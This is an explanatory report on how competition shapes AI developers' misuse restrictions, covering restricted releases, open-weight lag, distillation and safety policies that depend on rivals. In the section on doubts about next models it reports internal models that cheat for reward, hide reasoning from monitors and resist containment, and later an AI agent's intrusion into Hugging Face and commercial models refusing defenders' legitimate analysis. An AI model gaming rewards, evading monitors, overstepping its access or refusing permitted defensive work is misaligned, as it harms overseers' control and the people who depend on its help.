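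A restricted model is also harder to copy. Competitors can train their own models on a large number of a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic could watch for this far more easily with about 50 known customers than with millions. It was clearly worried about distillation, because Fable 5's classifiers also check for it and pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. Preventing distillation protects Anthropic's sales, but it also serves safety, since a competitor could release the copy without safeguards. Either motive would lead Anthropic to act the same way, so the evidence can't distinguish between them.

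The third benefit is sales to large firms, which fits the timing well. Glasswing's participants included some of the world's largest buyers of software and computing services, who could try the model for free and later pay to use it. By August, Anthropic was selling Mythos 5 scans to business customers at its usual token prices and working with security companies to build the model into their products. Free trials are a common way to win such customers, and this one may have been worth more to Anthropic than a few weeks of subscriptions.

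None of this shows that Anthropic restricted the model to make money. Some of its choices had commercial downsides. It began keeping records of business customers' traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks, and said that the change carried "real costs for us with customers". Blocking most biology questions must also have displeased drug companies. A company might accept these downsides because it cares about the harm, or because an attack traced to its model would damage its reputation. Safety was probably a real motive that commercial benefits made easier to act on.

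Companies facing competition are more likely to maintain restraint when it is profitable. Anthropic's restraint may still be temporary, because one of its three benefits will disappear once the company has more computing power.

### What a rival changed

Anthropic kept its restrictions, unlike the two identical sellers in the earlier example, who would both drop theirs if they had no liability. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public for almost seven weeks after GPT-5.5 went on sale, and when it released a comparable model, it blocked the dangerous requests.

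One reason may be that the safeguards bothered few customers. Anthropic said that Fable 5 passed a request to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. If friction in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.1, a seller would gain only about 0.011 by dropping its restrictions, and even a small risk of a lawsuit or public scandal could outweigh that gain.

The safeguards affect some users much more than the average user. A novelist will not notice the cyber safeguards, while a security researcher may find the public model nearly useless for work. Security researchers are also the customers a rival could most easily win by being less strict, and both companies offered them verified access. Competition for these customers may therefore have led the companies to target their restrictions better without removing them for everyone.

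Anthropic's haste affected the safeguards in a similar way. It said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and it released the model with too many restrictions rather than too few. If the classifiers worked as well as Anthropic's tests suggested, the haste mainly inconvenienced customers.

Rivals also gave Anthropic a reason to give defenders a head start through Glasswing, and limited how long that head start could last. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If Anthropic had expected to remain the only developer with such a model, it could have kept the model away from attackers indefinitely, and defenders would have had less need to hurry.

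Two companies' decisions over eight months can refute the claim that developers abandon every restriction when they have a close rival. They can't show whether competition increased misuse, because there was no frontier developer without rivals for comparison, and neither company reported in its announcements how many attacks its choices caused or prevented. After 12 June, the companies no longer made these decisions mostly on their own, which leaves 66 days of evidence. Both are American companies that sell hosted models and say they take misuse seriously, and a less cautious developer might have responded to Mythos quite differently.

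### What firms did with early access

Mosk's study provides the best evidence on whether Glasswing helped defenders. It uses public records of software flaws, which firms normally publish together with a fix. It mainly compares 13 firms with access (the twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese firms throughout, so none could join later and distort the comparison.

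The Glasswing firms are much larger than most of the Chinese firms, so Mosk compares growth in disclosures and not their level. The equation is

$$\log(1+N_{it})=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta\,G_{it}+\varepsilon_{it},$$

where $N_{it}$ is the number of flaws firm $i$ disclosed in month $t$, $\alpha_i$ captures the firm's usual level, $\delta_t$ captures whatever affected all firms that month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $G_{it}$ is 1 if the firm had access and 0 if not, so $\beta$ measures the additional growth among firms with access. For October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk estimates $\beta$ at 0.784, which means that disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws a month for each Glasswing firm, from an earlier average of 29.

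Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the increase was not limited to trivial flaws. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, as one would expect if the staff had a better tool. The typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the firms were not clearing a backlog of old reports. Mosk ran the same comparison for a date one year earlier and found no effect.

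Disclosures rose by about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China that weren't in the programme at its launch, which is a smaller and less certain estimate than the one relative to Chinese firms. Mosk had to end this second comparison in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference. Firms outside China could also use GPT-5.5 from late April, so a rival's public release may have reduced the advantage of being in Glasswing, though two months of data are too few to tell.

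Software outside the programme seems to have benefited slightly. Independent researchers now had to compete with Mythos to find flaws in the Glasswing firms' code. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They didn't become less active overall.

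This shift was smaller than the percentages suggest, because most of these researchers report very few flaws. By Mosk's figures, the 981 who had concentrated on Glasswing code would together have found roughly 28 more flaws a month elsewhere, compared with more than 5,000 new flaws recorded each month across all firms. Mosk also notes that part of the decline at Glasswing firms may continue a trend from 2025.

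The results on attacks are much weaker. The share of Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but that share can fall without any drop in attacks. If attackers exploit 2 of a firm's 100 disclosed flaws, and the firm then finds and discloses 100 more that nobody is exploiting, the share drops from 2% to 1% but the number of exploited flaws is still 2. This appears to be what happened, since Mosk finds no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to the large firms outside China, though the data are too sparse to rule out a moderate rise or fall. The study therefore measures defence rather than attacks prevented.

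The number didn't rise when disclosures more than doubled, which is still somewhat reassuring. But attackers didn't have Mythos during these months. According to Axios, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in only 31 minutes.

Mosk lists several other limits. Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese firms publish flaws under stricter national rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. The records cover only disclosed flaws, so they don't show how many exist or how many the firms have found. The firms may have found far more than they disclosed. Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, whereas the study implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Vendors repaired the flaws in Mosk's data as quickly as before, but many others may remain unrepaired. The records also don't show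 whether users installed the repairs.

The choice of comparison matters most for the question of competition. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access shows that a better model helps defenders find flaws. A general release would have given the excluded firms the same help, but it would have given it to attackers too. Judging the restriction requires knowing how many attacks a general release in April would have caused, which records of disclosed flaws cannot show.

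### Doubts about the next models

By November, staff at both companies were discussing whether to release their next models to the public. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew of the debates, and it doesn't show how widely employees share these doubts. Some sources think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

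Misuse is only a small part of what worries the sources, who describe models that cheat to earn rewards in training, hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them and are difficult to contain in tests. These are malfunction risks, and they remain even if a company doesn't release the model to customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

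Competition comes up in the report mainly as a fear among employees who understood what release could mean. They said they were afraid that executives would choose profit over safety. But companies can sometimes profit without a public release. One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics, much as Anthropic already did with Claude Security. Customers would pay for the results and have fewer ways to misuse the model. The two companies would still compete, but outsiders would find it harder to see how capable the models had become. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, hidden progress makes it harder for rivals to hold back.

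## When one rival publishes its weights

Anthropic and OpenAI could tighten, relax or withdraw access to their models in 2026 because both companies kept the weights private. Neither could stop another company from publishing the weights of a slightly weaker model. Once such a model is published, attackers whom the leading developer turns away can turn to it instead, and nobody can withdraw it. How much harm the leader's restrictions still prevent depends on how far behind the published model is, who can use it, and what attackers could have done without it.

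### How far behind open models are

The usual measure of the lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. In late May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the average lag in general capability at four months. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

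The lag in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z AI's open model GLM-5.2 shortly after its June release. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short security tasks. In simulated attacks on company networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. In October, Epoch AI used its own index of hacking ability to estimate that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind.

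Some of these figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones, but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in danger. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

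A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. This cost about $1,000 for each of six releases. Open models can also be very cheap to run. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

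### Counting only the misuse that a release adds

Suppose 100 attackers would each do one unit of harm with the leading developer's model, and its restrictions stop 80 of them. If those 80 have no alternative, the restrictions prevent 80 units of harm. If all 80 switch to a rival's open model that lets each do three-quarters as much harm, they still do 60 units, so the restrictions prevent only 20. The marginal risk of removing the restrictions therefore falls from 80 units to 20, although the leader's model is as dangerous as before. The marginal risk of the rival's release is 60 units, because it raises total harm from 20 to 80.

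The three-quarters figure is an average over very different crimes. A fraudster who needs convincing emails loses almost nothing by using a six-month-old model, but the rival's model doesn't help an attacker who needs a software flaw that only the leader's model can find. The leader's restrictions therefore still matter for the hardest attacks long after they have stopped mattering for routine ones.

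Marginal risk also depends on what the evaluator assumes is already available. If two rivals publish equally capable weights in the same week, each can correctly say that its own release added almost nothing, yet together they added 60. A series of releases can have the same effect, since each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a shared baseline is often difficult to establish.

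Zhang describes a case in which the baseline matters. Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's own closed frontier model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The release added a lot of freely available capability compared with a world without open models, but much less compared with what DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published.

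### Whom a restriction delays

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey asks whom a restriction slows down. In Commey's model, a laboratory can choose among controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey includes a rival's release only as one way of obtaining a substitute, alongside theft, copying and access bought through an intermediary.

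Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for substitutes if they can't get the model. So do defenders outside the selected group, such as volunteers who maintain free software. Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, $\lambda_S$ a year for the attackers and $\lambda_D$ for the defenders, so the average wait is $1/\lambda$ years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, the rates are 0.95 and 0.70, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. Opportunistic attackers don't search, and act only if access is easy.

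Commey discounts the future at a rate $\rho$ of 0.35 a year. The share of discounted future time during which a group has a substitute is then

$$F(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}.$$

This is 73% for the attackers and 67% for the defenders. Since $F$ rises with $\lambda$, a restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when $\lambda_S>\lambda_D$. In the baseline, their advantage is about 67 days.

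Who gains more from a release depends on these same rates and on how useful the model is to each group. After $t$ years, a release has increased a group's expected capability by $q\,e^{-\lambda t}$, where $q$ is the model's usefulness to that group and $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, a release adds more for the group that finds substitutes more slowly, which in the baseline is the defenders. But Commey gives an example in which attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders and still gain more from the release, because the model is five times as useful to them. Even if defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers, the release may be a mistake, since it also equips opportunistic attackers and can't be undone.

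### When release overtakes control

To compare open weights that carry default safeguards with controlled access, let $a$ be the yearly harm if sophisticated attackers have the capability all the time, and let $B$ be the yearly net benefit of all the release's other effects. Controlled access prevents harm of $a\,[1-F(\lambda_S)]$, so release is better if $B$ is larger than that. Rearranging gives a threshold for the attackers' rate,

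$$\lambda_S^*=\rho\,\frac{a-B}{B},$$

above which release is better. The threshold exists only if $B$ lies between 0 and $a$.

Most of the numbers here are Commey's baseline values. The calculation also assumes that a unit of capability does as much harm when an attacker has it as it prevents when a defender has it, which makes the harm $a$ equal to 1.10. Release gives users 0.260 in wider benefits and defenders 0.606 in extra protection. The losses are 0.211 from additional opportunistic misuse and 0.133 for the risk of publishing something that nobody can withdraw, so $B$ is 0.522. The threshold is then 0.39, which means release is better if sophisticated attackers would find a substitute within about 31 months on average. In the baseline, they find one in 13 months on average.

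| Change to the baseline | Release is better if attackers' average wait is below | Better policy at a wait of 12.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 months | Release |
| Opportunistic misuse costs twice as much | 13.5 months | Release, narrowly |
| Attackers' capability does twice as much harm | 10.7 months | Control |
| Broader participation adds no extra protection | 3.8 months | Control |
| Opportunistic misuse costs at least 3.5 times as much | No wait is short enough | Control |

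Broader participation matters so much because Commey assumes that many independent defenders protect more than a few selected ones could, by covering different programs, languages and countries. Without this effect, defenders still benefit from using the model themselves, but that is rarely enough to justify publication. Default safeguards weaken the case for publication further, because they slow defenders down while sophisticated attackers remove them. The safeguards can still be worthwhile because they deter opportunistic attackers, who may not know how to remove them or bother to try.

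Commey also compares all four policies in a fuller version, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. In the baseline, giving defenders a head start is slightly better than releasing open weights immediately with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards is best in 44%, the head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%.

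Those shares are not probabilities. The share for controlled access is 8% if the assumptions vary over narrower ranges and 32% if they vary over wider ones. The effect of individual assumptions on the ranking is more informative. Controlled access wins in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38% in the highest. The speed of attackers' substitution has less effect, lowering the share from 25% in the slowest quarter to 13% in the fastest. The number of less capable attackers who would newly gain access may matter more than whether foreign governments already have something comparable, which is often the focus of arguments about release. Commey lists that number among the quantities that nobody has measured.

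In at least one documented case, defenders needed an open model. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face investigated an autonomous agent's intrusion into its systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the recorded attack commands, so Hugging Face's team finished the work with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models as the main cause of the intrusion, so this was a malfunction and not misuse. One incident can't show how often defenders need open models.

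### What an open rival changes

Commey adds up the rates of independent routes to a substitute, so a rival's release is one more rate to add. If a rival publishes a comparable model after six months on average, that adds 2 a year to the rate for everybody, including opportunistic attackers.

| Chance of having a substitute within a year | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders | Opportunistic attackers |
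|---|---|---|---|
| No open rival | 61% | 50% | About 0% |
| Open rival | 95% | 93% | 86% |

The rival's release cuts the sophisticated attackers' advantage over defenders from 67 days to about 9, because defenders can download the weights too. But the release increases access most for opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have had almost none. If the benefit to defenders is modest, competition from an open developer therefore raises misuse even when the leader keeps all its restrictions.

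The leader's own choice also matters less. Without the rival, publishing its model would raise opportunistic attackers' chance of access within a year from about zero to 100%, but with the rival it would add only 14 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the rival's model is good enough for the task, so it applies better to fraud than to the most difficult attacks. It also assumes that people can use the weights at once. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips. Few small hospitals or petty criminals own that many, though both could pay a hosting company that does.

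### Falling costs and copying

Even without an open release, the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Sytsma concludes that controls can therefore weaken on their own even if policy stays the same. Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing raise that price and so buy a limited amount of time. If the cost halves every $h$ months, a control that multiplies it by $k$ buys

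$$h\log_2 k$$

months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability costs $1 million to reproduce, that the cost halves every six months, and that a criminal group would pay up to $62,500. The group can afford it after two years, and a control that quadruples the cost postpones that date by one year. But if a rival publishes comparable weights, and running them costs less than $62,500, the group can start immediately.

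Each additional group that wants the capability also needs watching. Sytsma therefore recommends forms of enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of groups. The time gained should go into defences at the later steps between model and harm, because the other things an attacker needs, such as materials and equipment for a biological attack, may stay scarce after the models are widely available.

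A leader can slow a rival that relies on distillation (training on the leader's answers) by restricting its model to known customers, but this doesn't slow the rival's independent research. Suppose half of the rate of 2 in the earlier example came from distillation. Blocking distillation completely would then double the rival's average delay from 6 months to 12. If distillation contributed only a tenth, blocking it would add less than a month. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes the effectiveness and cost of distillation as unresolved, so it isn't clear which case is more realistic.

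A rival can't easily learn from answers that the leader's model refuses to give. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If so, blocking dangerous requests also makes the distilled copies less dangerous. Kimi K3's weaker skills were the only protection in this case, because its own safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits and attacks.

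### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

For the next version, Moonshot limited the model's hacking skills by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

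| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. The released version still kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3, so an attacker who switched from Kimi K3 became much better equipped.

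Moonshot's goal makes more sense in terms of marginal risk. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already open and solved 85.7% of the tasks. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been the best open model on this test by almost 5 points. The cuts removed that lead, so on this measure the model gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from DeepSeek. But this standard loosens whenever a rival publishes a more capable model. If DeepSeek publishes one that solves 95% of the tasks, Moonshot could release a more dangerous model and still meet the standard.

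Removing the data is probably harder to undo than training a model to refuse, which AISI describes as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. To restore a missing skill, an attacker needs suitable data and enough computing power to retrain a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Those requirements would stop most amateurs but probably not a government. Removing the data may also have made the model less able to help defenders find flaws, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

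Competition didn't stop Moonshot from doing this, perhaps because most customers hardly noticed. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. As with Fable 5, a safeguard that barely affects ordinary users is easier to keep in a competitive market. Moonshot also had political reasons to look careful, because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

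### Why a developer gives its weights away

A developer that publishes its weights lets other companies host the model and compete with its own service. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can still be profitable. In the paper, an established developer sells its model to a company that builds an application on it. The developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, which ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights. More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, which increases its use. Some of what the developer discloses also helps the customer switch to a later competitor, but the customer learns how to work with the first model by using it, which makes switching less attractive.

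The developer's best level of openness falls and then rises as that learning gets stronger. If learning is weak, the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, so it opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can. If learning is stronger, the developer limits openness to make switching harder and keeps the fee high. If learning is very strong, the developer lowers the fee and opens the model up again, though not fully, because a customer with a lot of experience will stay.

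Misuse plays no part in this decision, and Xu and colleagues don't model it. A developer may publish weights because it can't keep its customers, whether or not the model is safe to publish. The decision can also change with the market. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, its 2026 model, while OpenAI added open models to its closed ones.

Commey adds that a developer may publish weights to turn a competitor's main product into a cheap commodity, attract companies that build compatible tools, or set a technical standard. The developer gets these benefits while misuse harms strangers, so it may publish more than is good for society. A closed developer can restrict access too much, because it earns money from the restriction whether or not it protects anybody, and it doesn't count what excluded defenders lose.

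Stock prices suggest that an open release threatens some rivals more than others. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, Taboga looked at the days around the announcement of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shares of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models) and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while contracts tied to the future share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by about 2% and 5%. Other news also moved markets on those days, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the release. But they fit Taboga's argument that large companies are protected by established customers, other products and the capacity to serve many users. Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded its capacity.

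Moonshot also sold hosted access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, and to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days. The Kimi K3 weights came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such a licence can protect a developer's revenue from law-abiding competitors.

### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

The argument for a gap is that people can learn about a model while its developer still controls it. If the most capable model is closed, its developer can discover a dangerous use and fix the safeguards or withdraw the model before anyone publishes the weights of an equivalent. Defenders also get time to prepare, which AISI gives as one reason to measure the gap. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025, when it approved its open gpt-oss models partly because they were behind the frontier. It released the more capable GPT-5 two days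 after them, without publishing its weights.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) argues that such a gap would leave everyone dependent on a few companies for an essential technology. Users of a closed model can't inspect it for hidden faults, adapt it freely or be sure that their data stays private. The commentary accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. It replies that banks, software companies and sellers of dangerous materials can also prevent harm, and that restrictions need solid evidence of a serious risk. Its claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages was defensible at the time. The Firefox exploits and the rise in Moonshot's test scores make it untenable for hacking in late 2026, but the arguments about privacy and dependence are as strong as before.

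The two sides disagree partly about how much a delay of a few months matters. The gap was between three and seven months on most 2026 measures, and it didn't prevent the steep fall in prices that the OECD found. A short gap therefore seems compatible with strong competition for most uses. It matters more for a hospital or a security team that needs the best available model on its own machines.

Ending the gap might also do less to weaken the leading companies than AI Frontiers hopes. If Taboga is right about what protects them, they would keep much of their advantage even if anyone could download an equally good model. In the 18 months after DeepSeek published its R1 model, use of open models rose sharply, but use of closed ones kept growing too. Xu and colleagues find that forcing a developer to be fully open can leave users worse off overall, because a developer that had charged a low fee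 to keep its customer may give up on keeping that customer and raise the fee.

CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, warns that a single dominant provider could become too big to fail and weaken the government's hold over it, while a decentralised market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI. For misuse alone, a real gap between the newest models and open ones has clear value because it keeps the newest capabilities away from opportunistic attackers for some months, but no single country can guarantee one. American export controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but, as Commey points out, they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. If only American developers had to hold back their open models, attackers would download Chinese ones, which in December were already about three months ahead of the best American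 open model.

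## Safeguard commitments that depend on what rivals do

If attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, a developer may wonder whether its own restrictions are worth the trouble they cause its customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all address this in their policies for handling severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Most of this risk management is voluntary, so a company can usually rewrite its own rules.

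### What the policies allow

The most explicit clause appears in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with dangerous abilities in areas such as biology or hacking. But if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

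According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

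The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ones against people with basic technical training who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. For new types of weapons, it recommends that developers make misuse difficult even for well-funded teams, but if acting alone, Anthropic promises only to apply protections like its present ones to more kinds of request. Anthropic therefore cannot use a rival's release to justify weakening its existing biological safeguards, but such a release may affect whether it meets the higher standard. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking, so Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview seem to have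 gone beyond what the thresholds required.

Anthropic may also go ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks. If it does, it has to report how its model and safeguards compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the decision. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can decide.

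Some of Anthropic's commitments could make it more careful because of its rivals. They apply to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic says it has reached this threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it has committed to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic has committed to match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment is likely to bind Anthropic at present, because its rivals are too close for it to have a clear lead, and the second commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model lacks strong safeguards.

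Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, allows the company to consider rivals in its ordinary risk assessment, including what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It may also protect a model's weights less strictly if comparable public models have weaker security. An internal body must approve each release, and for the most dangerous capabilities staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. These provisions don't include OpenAI's promises to acknowledge an adjustment publicly and to stay more protective than rivals. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

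Google lists rivals' models as a factor in assessing safeguards against misuse, but omits them from its otherwise similar list for models that might act against their developers' intentions. The difference makes sense because an attacker whom Google turns away can go to another company, whereas a fault in Google's own model is no less dangerous if another company's model shares it.

### Should a developer follow a careless rival?

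An example with invented figures shows the reasoning behind these clauses. Suppose misuse does $100 million of harm if neither of two developers has safeguards, and $20 million if both do. If only one has them, the harm is $90 million, because most of the people it blocks go to the other. Each developer earns $50 million if both make the same choice, but if only one drops its safeguards, it takes $10 million of business from the other. Each also counts one-fifth of the total harm as its own cost, because it either cares about the victims or expects the public to blame the whole industry.

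The table gives each developer's earnings minus its share of the harm, in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps safeguards | B drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | A: 46, B: 46 (total harm 20) | A: 22, B: 42 (total harm 90) |
| **A drops safeguards** | A: 42, B: 22 (total harm 90) | A: 30, B: 30 (total harm 100) |

If B drops its safeguards, A does better by dropping its own (30 against 22), because they would then prevent only $10 million of harm and cost A $10 million in business. But as long as B keeps its safeguards, A does better by keeping its own (46 against 42). In the earlier example, sellers without liability gained from dropping restrictions whatever the other did. Here, both developers can keep their safeguards, and a clause that applies only after a rival drops its safeguards gives neither developer a reason to go first.

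The argument for following B holds only if attackers could use B's model as a good substitute for A's. If B's model were so much weaker that A's safeguards still prevented more than $50 million of harm, A would do better to keep them. A rival's model may be a good substitute for some crimes and not for others, so a developer would have to consider each kind of misuse separately.

OpenAI's clause drew criticism soon after publication (Fortune, 2025). The obvious objection is that if every developer has such a clause, they can all weaken their safeguards to match the least careful one. In the example, a developer that counted less than one-seventh of the harm as its own cost would drop its safeguards even if its rival kept them. The rival would then follow, and total harm would rise from $20 million to $100 million. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this.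 If the rival's safeguards stopped 30% of harmful attempts and OpenAI's stopped 80%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 31% and still keep that promise. The protection would have to come from the clause's condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

However, $70 million of the $80 million increase comes from the first developer's decision, and only $10 million from the second's decision to follow. A clause matters more if it affects whether anybody makes the first move, and it could discourage that move. Suppose B counts one-tenth of the harm. If A will never drop its safeguards, B gains by dropping its own (51 against 48). If B expects A to follow, dropping them yields only 40, so B does better to keep them. This deterrent requires A to notice the change and respond quickly. Anthropic gives a related reason for its commitments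 about competitors, which it hopes may help avoid an accidental "race to the bottom".

A threat to weaken safeguards if a rival does won't deter a developer that ignores the harm altogether. The threat also comes too late once a developer has published its model's weights. For as long as that model remains useful to attackers, other developers could cite its release as a reason to weaken their own safeguards. Companies could also misjudge their rivals' safeguards, which they have to assess from outside. If company A wrongly concludes that company B has weakened its safeguards and responds by dropping its own, B then has a real reason to do the same.

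Anthropic also worries about the least careful developer, but uses this as an argument against unilateral promises. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, it argues, the others will set the pace and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. This is a better argument against a unilateral pause than against unilateral safeguards. A company can keep blocking dangerous requests while it trains its next model, and although it may lose some customers, it will probably stay at the frontier.

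In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the following five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts saw a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. With practical countermeasures, they put that chance at between 5% and 10%, but they still saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. They apparently expected serious misuse risk to remain even if governments and companies did more about competition. These figures are opinions, and the competition category covers the release of error-prone systems as well as misuse.

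### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic slowed down in November 2026 without making its decision depend on what rivals did. Constantin reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which had delayed some launches. It had also postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. The release pause addresses misuse by customers, while the training delay is meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's own behaviour.

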